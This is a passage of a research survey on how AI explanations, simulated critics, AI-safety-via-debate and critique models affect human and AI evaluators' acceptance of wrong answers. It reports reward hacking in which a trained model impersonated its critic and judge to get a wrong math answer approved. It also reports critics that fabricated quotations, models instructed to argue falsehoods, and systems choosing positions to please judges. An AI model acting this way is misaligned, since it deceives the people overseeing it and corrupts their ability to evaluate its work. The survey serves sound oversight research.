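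## Explanations for and against an AI answer

Studies of refutation texts test corrections that are true. Researchers who study AI explanations show people both right and wrong answers, so they can count how often people accept a wrong one. A few have also shown people arguments against the AI's answer, but without the replies that a dialogue with a simulated critic includes.

### Explanations of wrong answers

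Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told language models to argue for wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of. The official answer was "control", and ChatGPT argued for "trouble". Online workers rated how convincing the wrong answers were, from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's raised it by only 0.06 and ChatGPT's by only 0.10.

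These ratings are only a rough guide. The average rating before any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 for the same answers, so the choice of raters affected the ratings more than the explanations did. The researchers had also picked wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones.

The study's instructions included something like a simulated critic. Each explanation had to give a sentence on why every other option was wrong, so when an explanation argued for a wrong answer, readers saw the right answer mentioned and dismissed. The study had no version without these dismissals, so it can't show whether they made the wrong answer more convincing.

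An AI system may persuade evaluators without being instructed to. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI models judged answers to questions about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. The judges were not human, but developers increasingly use such models to rate answers during training.

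In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans obscure factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI system. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Explanations of wrong answers also raised participants' confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. An earlier, smaller experiment by Si and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues describe, also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers.

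Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, participants were likely to ask one in 65.3% of cases, compared with 27.6% when it also gave an explanation. For the engineer with the migration script, a follow-up question would be the best chance of learning about the empty keys.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, and participants relied on those less. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own figures, about 213 million out of 430 million, come to about half. As in Park and colleagues' study of AI reasoning, readers could notice the contradiction in the text itself. The migration dialogue contains no contradiction for readers to notice.

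Explanations can also help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only an AI's prediction answered 48.5% of questions correctly, while those who also saw a language model's explanation answered 72.5% correctly. The second group also recovered from the AI's mistakes more often, but still less than half the time. An LSAT question contains the facts needed to check an explanation, whereas Kim and colleagues' trivia questions did not. The migration script is between the two, because the engineer can read the code but the empty keys are in the database.

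### Five ways to present an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Vardhan Palod, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem alone. Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

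They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer alone.** Participants saw the problem and the AI's answer.
- **Raw reasoning.** They also saw the full text that the model DeepSeek R1 had produced while working on the problem.
- **Summary.** They saw a summary of that text in under 250 words, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display.
- **Supporting explanation.** A second model, DeepSeek V3, received the answer and wrote up to 250 words on why it was correct, even when it wasn't.
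- **Arguments for and against.** DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct, then up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. Researchers call this a *contrastive explanation*.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Responses rating the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | not asked |
| Raw reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
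| Summary | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Supporting explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The second column of figures, the rate of false acceptance, follows from the first and third. Half the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranging gives:

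false acceptance = 1 + share of right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

- Answer alone: 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533
- Supporting explanation: 1 + 0.750 − 2 × 0.583 = 0.584
- Arguments for and against: 1 + 0.677 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.469

Palod and colleagues also report these rates directly, as 54.2%, 58.0% and 46.9%. The small differences come from slight inconsistencies between their tables.

Participants accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they saw arguments for and against an answer than when they saw the answer alone. They accepted 57.3% of all answers in both cases, so the overall acceptance rate doesn't show this effect.

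The paper's main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share can fall just because people accept more right answers. False trust was lower with a supporting explanation (43.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%), even though the explanation led people to accept more wrong answers.

### How firm are the results?

Each false-acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, since 25 people judged four wrong answers each. Participants accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 45 of 96 when they saw arguments for and against. The difference was not significant (p = .156).

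In a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between problems, participants were significantly more accurate with arguments for and against than with the supporting explanation (p = .017) or the answer alone (p = .032). Accuracy with the supporting explanation did not differ significantly from accuracy with the answer alone (p = .464). But when the researchers directly compared the percentages for arguments for and against and for the supporting explanation, the range of plausible differences included zero.

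In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who read the raw reasoning were as accurate as those who read arguments for and against the answer. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, those who read the raw reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and roughly the same share of the wrong ones. These figures cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that only arguments for and against really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

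People's ratings again did not reflect what helped them. Participants most often called the supporting explanation helpful, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it.

Unanswered objections may also make people who know the subject less accurate. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0% of judgments were correct with the AI's answer alone and 61.5% with arguments for and against. Few participants said this, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Among those who couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the AI's answer alone and 56.7% with arguments for and against. Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment, but the analysis covers only what they accepted.

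### How strong were the objections?

The paper prints one example of DeepSeek V3's objections, made against an AI solution that correctly evaluates an integral as π²/4 − 2. The objections are that someone might misapply the symmetry of the function, get −1 instead of 1 at one step, or forget to halve the result. None of these identifies an error in the solution, and according to the objections themselves, forgetting to halve would give a value that isn't among the four options. Most of the warnings would apply equally well to many other integrals.

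These objections are weak, but a right answer has no fatal flaw for a critic to find, so we can't tell from this example what V3 wrote about the wrong answers. Participants were responding to strong objections if V3 found the actual mistakes, but if it listed only possible slips, then a weak critic reduced false acceptance just by making people doubtful.

The results don't show whether evaluators were responding to accurate objections or to vague doubts. Seeing arguments for and against an answer, rather than only a supporting explanation, lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 11 points and of right answers by about 7. Vague doubts would probably lower both by similar amounts, while accurate objections would mainly lower acceptance of wrong answers. The 4-point difference is too small to interpret because each figure is based on about 100 judgments. Independent experts could rate how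 well each objection identified the mistake, and the researchers could then compare how often evaluators accepted wrong answers after seeing strong or weak objections.

V3's instructions required it to object to every answer, like the devil's advocate in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, so it was not an independent critic. It also wrote the arguments in favor, so both sides came from one writer, as in a simulated dialogue. But its instructions didn't tell it to make either side win.

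### What if the AI had replied?

The study supports showing people objections, but it didn't test refuting them. V3's objections came last and nobody answered them, so participants had to decide how much the objections mattered.

A sixth condition would test the difference. V3 would write the same arguments for and against, then reply to each objection. For the integral, V3 could easily give true replies, because the function has the required symmetry, the step does come to 1, and the solution does halve the result. Readers would probably become more confident, and they would be right to accept the answer.

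Now suppose the AI's answer is wrong because of a mistake that V3 overlooked. V3 could raise the same three doubts and give the same three true replies. Readers might become just as confident, even though none of the three steps they watched the author check contained the mistake.

In O'Keefe's summary of persuasion experiments, messages that raised objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that answered them were slightly more persuasive. If the same holds for AI explanations, answering the objections would cancel the drop in false acceptance and might push the rate above the 58% found with the supporting explanation. Nobody has tested this, and findings about opinions on products may not apply to exam problems with right and wrong answers.

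### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also gave people arguments on both sides, but each argument supported a definite answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that agrees with what one already believes. An extended version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, medicine, and an invented language called Lojban. A language model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants first guessed alone. Half then read two arguments by a language model, one for each option. Everyone then questioned a chatbot freely and gave a final answer with a probability.

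Participants who read both arguments answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the others. Their improvement from first guess to final answer was not significantly greater than the others'. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so participants would have done slightly better by always copying it.

The arguments seem to have helped participants be more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The arguments also made people less deferential. Without them, the average shift toward the model's answer would take someone from 50% to about 83% sure of it, compared with about 74% for those who had read the arguments.

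Participants who read both arguments deferred less to the AI, but their probability estimates were less accurate. Their Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who hadn't read the arguments. Participants who hadn't read them tended to trust the model confidently, which works well when it is right three times out of four. Palod and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, so doubt was more useful in their study. The value of showing objections therefore depends partly on how often the AI errs.

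These results are harder to interpret because the chatbot sometimes contradicted the model's earlier answer. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer. In most of the others, participants noticed contradictions in what it said or pieced together the answer from several questions.

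As in Palod and colleagues' study, nobody rebutted either argument. The reader could compare two cases and then ask about both.

### Questions chosen by the system under test

Asking a chatbot questions doesn't necessarily expose its mistakes. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed 399 of the conversations, all about factual questions. Conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong answer.

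They suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise trusted the model. Hard questions may also have led to long conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that asking more was harmful. But the strategy they describe would stop working once the model had all of its users' knowledge, because users would then know nothing they could use to correct it.

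Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave people much more time. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that the answers were usually, but not always, correct. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

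GPT-4 thus chose the questions used to test its own answers, as the writer of a simulated dialogue does, but participants had to find the answers to those questions themselves. Experts reviewed the questions for the twelve answers GPT-4 got wrong. They judged only 39% of these questions likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

Participants who received GPT-4's questions answered 73% correctly and those who didn't answered 74%, which is not a significant difference. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Confidence in wrong answers rose about as much in both groups, so GPT-4's choice of questions can't explain the increase.

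The participants' notes suggest what happened. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. But a layperson with 20 minutes to study surgery or the law of evidence may be unlikely to find a real mistake, so finding none should hardly raise their confidence.

An engineer who checked the column names and found them correct could make the same error. Reading a dialogue that reports such a check might have the same effect with less work. However, these participants did their own research rather than reading a dialogue.

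### Conversations and static hints

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversation with a single message. In the third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of their answers. Some talked with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to say false things. Others saw one sentence stating which answer was supposedly correct.

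On the last question, the AI always argued against the student's correct answer, which students were on average 95% sure of. The AI persuaded 42% of students to switch to the wrong answer when it used conversation and 17% when it used the hint.

The hint gave no reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasons from that of conversation. A written explanation containing GPT-4.5's arguments might have persuaded nearly as many people as the conversation did. Results were mixed in earlier comparisons that used written arguments to test whether conversation is more persuasive than text.

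The students' experience with the assistant protected them only if they were told the right answers. Some students had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four questions. When the researchers revealed the correct answer each time, that assistant persuaded only 21% of students in conversation on the last question, compared with 67% for an assistant that had been right every time. Without this feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, and the difference was not significant. Readers of AI-written dialogues often get no feedback either, so repeatedly seeing skeptics concede too easily may not make them suspicious.

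Conversation may nevertheless have helped students notice bad arguments. On the first four questions, GPT-4.5 persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it and received no feedback when it argued for a true answer, and 48% when it argued for a false one. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion can show the strengths of a correct position. If so, readers of a finished dialogue don't get that help. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers found no such advantage for true answers on the last question of their first two experiments, where students were unsure of their answers from the start.

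## Debate between AI systems

In most of the experiments on AI explanations, one model wrote everything that evaluators read, including any objections. In debate, an opponent raises the objections and wins only if the judge rejects the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too difficult for people to judge directly.

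### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner, perhaps the system that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The systems play many of these games during training and learn from the verdicts. After training, users can take the system's answer without running a debate.

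Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska", and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each of these statements could change the verdict if the debate ended there. The debate should end when one side resigns because it expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of being ready to decide is a poor guide to when to stop, because a judge who stopped at "Bali" would never have heard about the passport. The skeptic's concession in the migration dialogue resembles a resignation, except that the skeptic had nothing to lose by conceding.

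The vacation debate leaves out most of the relevant facts, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. A single line of argument can represent all the others if both sides always make their strongest reply, since a debater with a better objection would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner of a game between two strong players probably played better.

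All this depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They consider whether this holds in a given setting to be an empirical question. The judge also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In the debate about the migration script, Bob would have to be able to query the old database and show the engineer the real result.

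### Why one author has the opposite incentive

Suppose an AI system defends the faulty migration script, and a skeptic can raise one point before the engineer decides. The acceptance rates in this table are invented.

| What the skeptic raises | Chance that the engineer accepts the script | Reward to an opposing debater | Reward to an author of both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows with an empty key | 10% | 0.10 lost, 0.90 gained | 0.10 |
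| Nothing | 70% | 0.70 lost, 0.30 gained | 0.70 |
| A misspelled column name | 85% | 0.85 lost, 0.15 gained | 0.85 |

An opposing debater does best by asking about empty keys. If the system that wrote the script expects that question, it does better to repair the script than to defend it. The debater's incentive to find faults therefore encourages that system to avoid them.

For an AI system that writes both parts and is rewarded when the engineer accepts, the ranking is reversed. Asking about empty keys is the worst choice, and asking about spelling is even better than silence. The system also has little incentive to repair the script, since nobody in the dialogue will mention the fault.

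Logical notation shows the difference clearly. Let H be the yes-or-no verdict the judge gives on question q after reading answer x and objection y.

- Explanation: ∃x H(q, x). Some answer exists that the judge accepts.
- Debate: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Some answer exists that the judge accepts whatever the objection.
- Scripted dialogue: ∃x ∃y H(q, x, y). Some answer and some objection exist that together lead the judge to accept.

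Irving and colleagues use the formulas for explanation and debate. The formula for a scripted dialogue looks almost the same as the debate formula, but it is logically equivalent to the explanation formula, because x and y can count as one longer explanation. In their theory, a judge that can run only fast computations can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, with the help of one speaker. With two opposed speakers and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go and that most researchers believe is much larger than NP. With a scripted dialogue, the judge can settle only problems in NP, however many rounds the dialogue has. Irving and colleagues offer these results only as analogies, since they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

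### Two debaters from one model

This argument depends on who gains from the verdict, so both debaters can be copies of the same model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Google model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it wrote a critique of it. Each role reasoned in private. A weaker model then judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. In contrast, a model that scripts a whole dialogue in support of an answer receives a single reward for both voices.

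For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without an opponent. Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called *reward hacking*. It also learned to impersonate Bob or the judge inside its own solution. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%.

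One of the solutions that Kenton and colleagues print is about an office. During the day a boss puts nine numbered letters, one at a time and in order, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. If letter 8 was typed before lunch, how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? Alice assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch, and got 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can be finished already or can take any of k + 1 places in the order, so the right answer is

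Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704, summed over k from 0 to 7.

Alice's solution also included a review attributed to Bob, which approved five steps one by one, including the mistaken one, and ended with "Bob can't find flaws". Approving remarks attributed to the judge came next. The real judge accepted 128.

The model invented a simulated critic without being asked to. Its prompt had only warned that an opponent named Bob, who was absent from these runs, would look for errors. This is the clearest evidence so far that training for approval can produce simulated critics who endorse wrong answers, but it doesn't show how much the invented Bob contributed to the judge's errors. The same solutions also used authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and the judge never mentioned Bob's approval in its printed reasoning about the letters. The judge was also an AI model, and its instructions stated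 that Bob was absent.

When Alice had a real opponent, the impersonations did not develop. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for matching the known correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which may matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The comparison is based on four training runs with an opponent and three without.

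The rewards also changed how often the critic conceded. The researchers usually told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, whatever his instructions. In another test they told him to support wrong solutions and attack right ones. At first he overlooked blatant errors or accepted flawed mathematics, much like the skeptic in a scripted dialogue. Later, with a weak judge, he bluffed and invented errors, yet Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as when Bob had his usual instructions. In preliminary runs, a separate critic that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than no critic.

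### Critics that exploit the judge

A debater who wins by defeating answers also benefits from defeating correct ones. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic, Bob, wrote longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge was biased toward long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved this problem but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

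They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason in private and had to answer in under 50 words. Bob routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the weak judge more reliable, although she resorted to capital letters and accusations. Her reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. They describe a similar experiment, also from 2026, in which answers became more accurate even though the critic had learned to win with spurious objections.

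These critics make a judge reject right answers, whereas a weak simulated critic makes an evaluator accept wrong ones. Bob always has a reason to object, as did the devil's advocate in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, so a judge can learn only from the content of his objections.

A debater can still influence evaluators in other ways when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can keep winning with accurate statements while choosing and framing them to serve some other aim. For example, debaters who rightly conclude that the migration script is faulty might mention only the true details that make one company's database look bad.

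### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues ran a small first test on images of handwritten digits, in which two AI agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In the first tests on reading comprehension, people played every role. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story and could show verified quotes from it, but the judge had not read it. In the consultancies used for comparison, the consultant had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right half the time.

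Kenton and colleagues summarize the results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that longer debates helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got positive results with language models, also using a text hidden from the judge. An earlier 2024 paper by Kenton and others found more mixed results when the debaters had no hidden text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first case of judges becoming more accurate because models were trained to debate. A previous attempt had shown no significant gain.

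Unlike the reader of a scripted dialogue, the judge in a consultancy can ask questions. Even so, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael's consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Someone scripting a dialogue should find it easier to obscure evidence, because they also write the questions.

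### People judging debate and consultancy

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured the accuracy and confidence of people who judged AI debates. They analyzed answers from 507 people recruited online. Each person first chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

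Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for each statement, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Others exchanged messages with one copy, which argued for either the true or the false statement. Afterward everyone chose again. One group that had read a debate answered a different question on the same general topic, to test whether the benefit carried over. Most of the remaining participants read a debate and then discussed it in groups.

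| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

The improvement after debate was significant (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy changed more minds than debate did (43% compared with 25%), but about equally in both directions. This would happen if people tended to follow the consultant whichever statement it defended.

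Consultancy made people 16 points more confident and no more accurate, so it misled them in the sense defined at the start. Debate made them about 10 points more confident, but also more accurate. People who were highly confident after a debate were right more often. Among all participants who had read a debate on the question they answered, including some who later joined a discussion, 61.3% were correct, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75.

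The comparison between the two formats is less secure than it looks in the table. People in the debate condition happened to start well below 50%, so they had more room to improve. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives p ≈ .25 for the difference in final accuracy and p ≈ .03 for the difference in improvement, without correction for multiple tests. Two other groups also read a debate, and their accuracy improved less. Before any discussion, it rose by 11 points among people who were about to talk with other participants and by 4 points among those about to talk with AI models. Neither gain was significant alone. Pooling these two groups with the 92 people in the table gives a rise from 48% to 59% in 324 people, and this gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16.

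Most of the gain in accuracy in the debate condition came from people who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Discussion afterward raised confidence but not accuracy. In the groups of people, confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

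The debate readers could not ask questions, whereas the consultancy participants could question the consultant for three rounds. Reading two opposed speakers seems to have helped people more than being able to question one. A reader of a scripted dialogue has neither truly opposed speakers nor a chance to ask questions. Researchers could use the same materials to test how much the opposition matters. They could have Claude Opus 4.5 write an entire dialogue in favor of one assigned statement, with a skeptic who concedes, and compare people who read it with people who read the real debates.

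AI judges did not benefit as reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. The stronger judges probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon correct answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) likewise found that, in tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy only if the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

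### Who speaks last

The debaters in this experiment wrote each round at the same time, without seeing each other's latest argument. The researchers chose this arrangement because of their own earlier results. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 questions without a factual answer, mostly moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance in every pairing except one.

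The second speaker can respond to what the first has just said, and nobody can answer its final statement. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages. Its only judge was a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it doesn't show whether people react the same way. In Palod and colleagues' study, the arguments against an AI answer always came last, which may account for part of the drop in false acceptance.

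In a scripted dialogue, the advocate usually replies to each objection and the skeptic then agrees. Irving and colleagues' vacation example shows how this can mislead a judge even when every statement is true. If Alice always had the last word, the debate would end with the missing passport, and the judge would choose Alaska without learning about the expedited service. Readers of a scripted dialogue have to think of the next reply themselves, and the skeptic's agreement gives them a reason not to try.

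Giving the skeptic the last word would not solve the problem by itself. An author who wants the answer accepted could end on a trivial doubt, which might make the dialogue seem even more candid. The effect of the last word depends on whether the other speaker was trying to win. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Bob was trying to win, and his critiques contained false claims that Alice had a reason to correct, so giving her the last word helped a weak judge.

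### Arguing against one's own view

An AI system that believes its answer must argue against its own view when it writes the skeptic's lines. The 2025 study tested how well models do this. The researchers first asked each model about each scenario several times, in different words, and kept only the scenarios on which all four models gave consistent answers. In the debates, all four were more persuasive when defending the position they had favored beforehand. A simulated skeptic may therefore be weak even when the system tries to make it strong.

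GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written about the same scenario, one supporting the model's own view and one opposing it. GPT-5 tended to rate the opposing argument as clearer and more relevant. If the same is true of simulated skeptics, a skeptic could sound impressive and still lose, and readers might then take that loss as strong evidence for the answer.

However, the difference in persuasiveness may exist because the debaters and the judge, all language models, agreed about which position was right. The judge chose the same position in about 85% of repeated debates on a scenario, whoever was arguing for it. Because the questions had no right answers, the study also can't show whether a debater's belief in a position helps the judge find the truth.

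The debaters' skill also affected who won. After the researchers adjusted for which side each model had argued, OpenAI's o3 beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 76% of their debates. A win between such unequal opponents is weaker evidence for the winning answer, since the stronger debater might win from either side. An AI that scripts both sides of a dialogue can make them as unequal as it likes, and the reader has no win rate to show how unequal they are.

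When the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own, the model also often chose to defend the judge's side. Models rarely changed sides without a description of the judge. A system that writes for approval might likewise choose the conclusion its evaluator favors, then write a dialogue in which a simulated critic argues against that conclusion and loses.

### Questioning a single model

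Most people who use AI have no opposing system to consult, but they can question the one that gave the answer. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this questioning justifies accepting a claim. In their mathematical model, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the AI responds. Asking for clarification can help a person decide what to check next, but the reply doesn't count as evidence.

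Their example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. An organizer who picks one of J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict if there is one. With 20 requirements and a single conflict, 60 independent random checks would all miss it with probability

(1 − 1/20)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Adding checks can make a review more likely to reject a true claim, because people make mistakes. If the organizer wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks and rejects the schedule at the first failure, a schedule with no conflicts passes 60 checks only about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). A review therefore needs enough checks to catch false claims but few enough for true ones to pass. Zhang and colleagues prove when a review can do both, given how reliably a person can carry out each check, but they did not test people.

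The engineer could use the same method on the migration script. Suppose that 300 of the old database's 50,000 rows have an empty key. If the engineer copies 500 randomly chosen rows with the script and looks for each one in the new database, the chance of missing the fault is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the AI system chooses the 500 rows, or the question its own skeptic asks, the engineer cannot calculate that chance.

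## Critique models

The engineer could also ask a second AI system only what is wrong with the migration script. Developers build critique models for such requests. A critique model takes a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's faults, usually next to the lines they concern. Unlike a debater with an assigned side, it doesn't defend a rival answer, and the answer's author need not reply. The evaluator reads the comments and decides which are right.

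The same language model can serve as a critique model or write a simulated critic's lines, but the tasks differ. Developers ask a critique model for the most serious faults it can find, and may reward it for finding real ones, so nothing in the task encourages it to stop at misspelled column names. It could still miss the empty keys, because they are in the old database and not in the script.

### What critiques helped people find

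OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test of the idea. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on human-written critiques of short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid labelers then looked for flaws in new summaries, either without help or with eight of the model's critiques. The same model had written some of these summaries.

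Labelers found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they had the critiques. Their average rating also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with the critiques. The critiques could have only made people pickier, so the researchers had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Labelers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers of these summaries accepted as valid 73% of the criticisms labelers made alone and 71% of those they made with critiques. The critiques thus helped people find more real flaws without making their criticisms noticeably less reliable, although labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

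The same study bears on whether an AI system that leaves out an objection has detected the fault. Saunders and colleagues found that the model was better at telling that a summary was flawed than at describing the flaw, and larger models did not close the gap. A system might therefore classify the migration script as faulty if asked for a yes-or-no verdict, yet never mention the empty keys in a critique. The pattern reversed on two of the study's four artificial tasks, so it isn't a general rule.

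### Rewarding a critic for real faults

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They used RLHF, with people rating critiques instead of answers. A familiar problem is that raters may not notice when a critique misses a serious fault, and will then reward a weak critic as much as a strong one.

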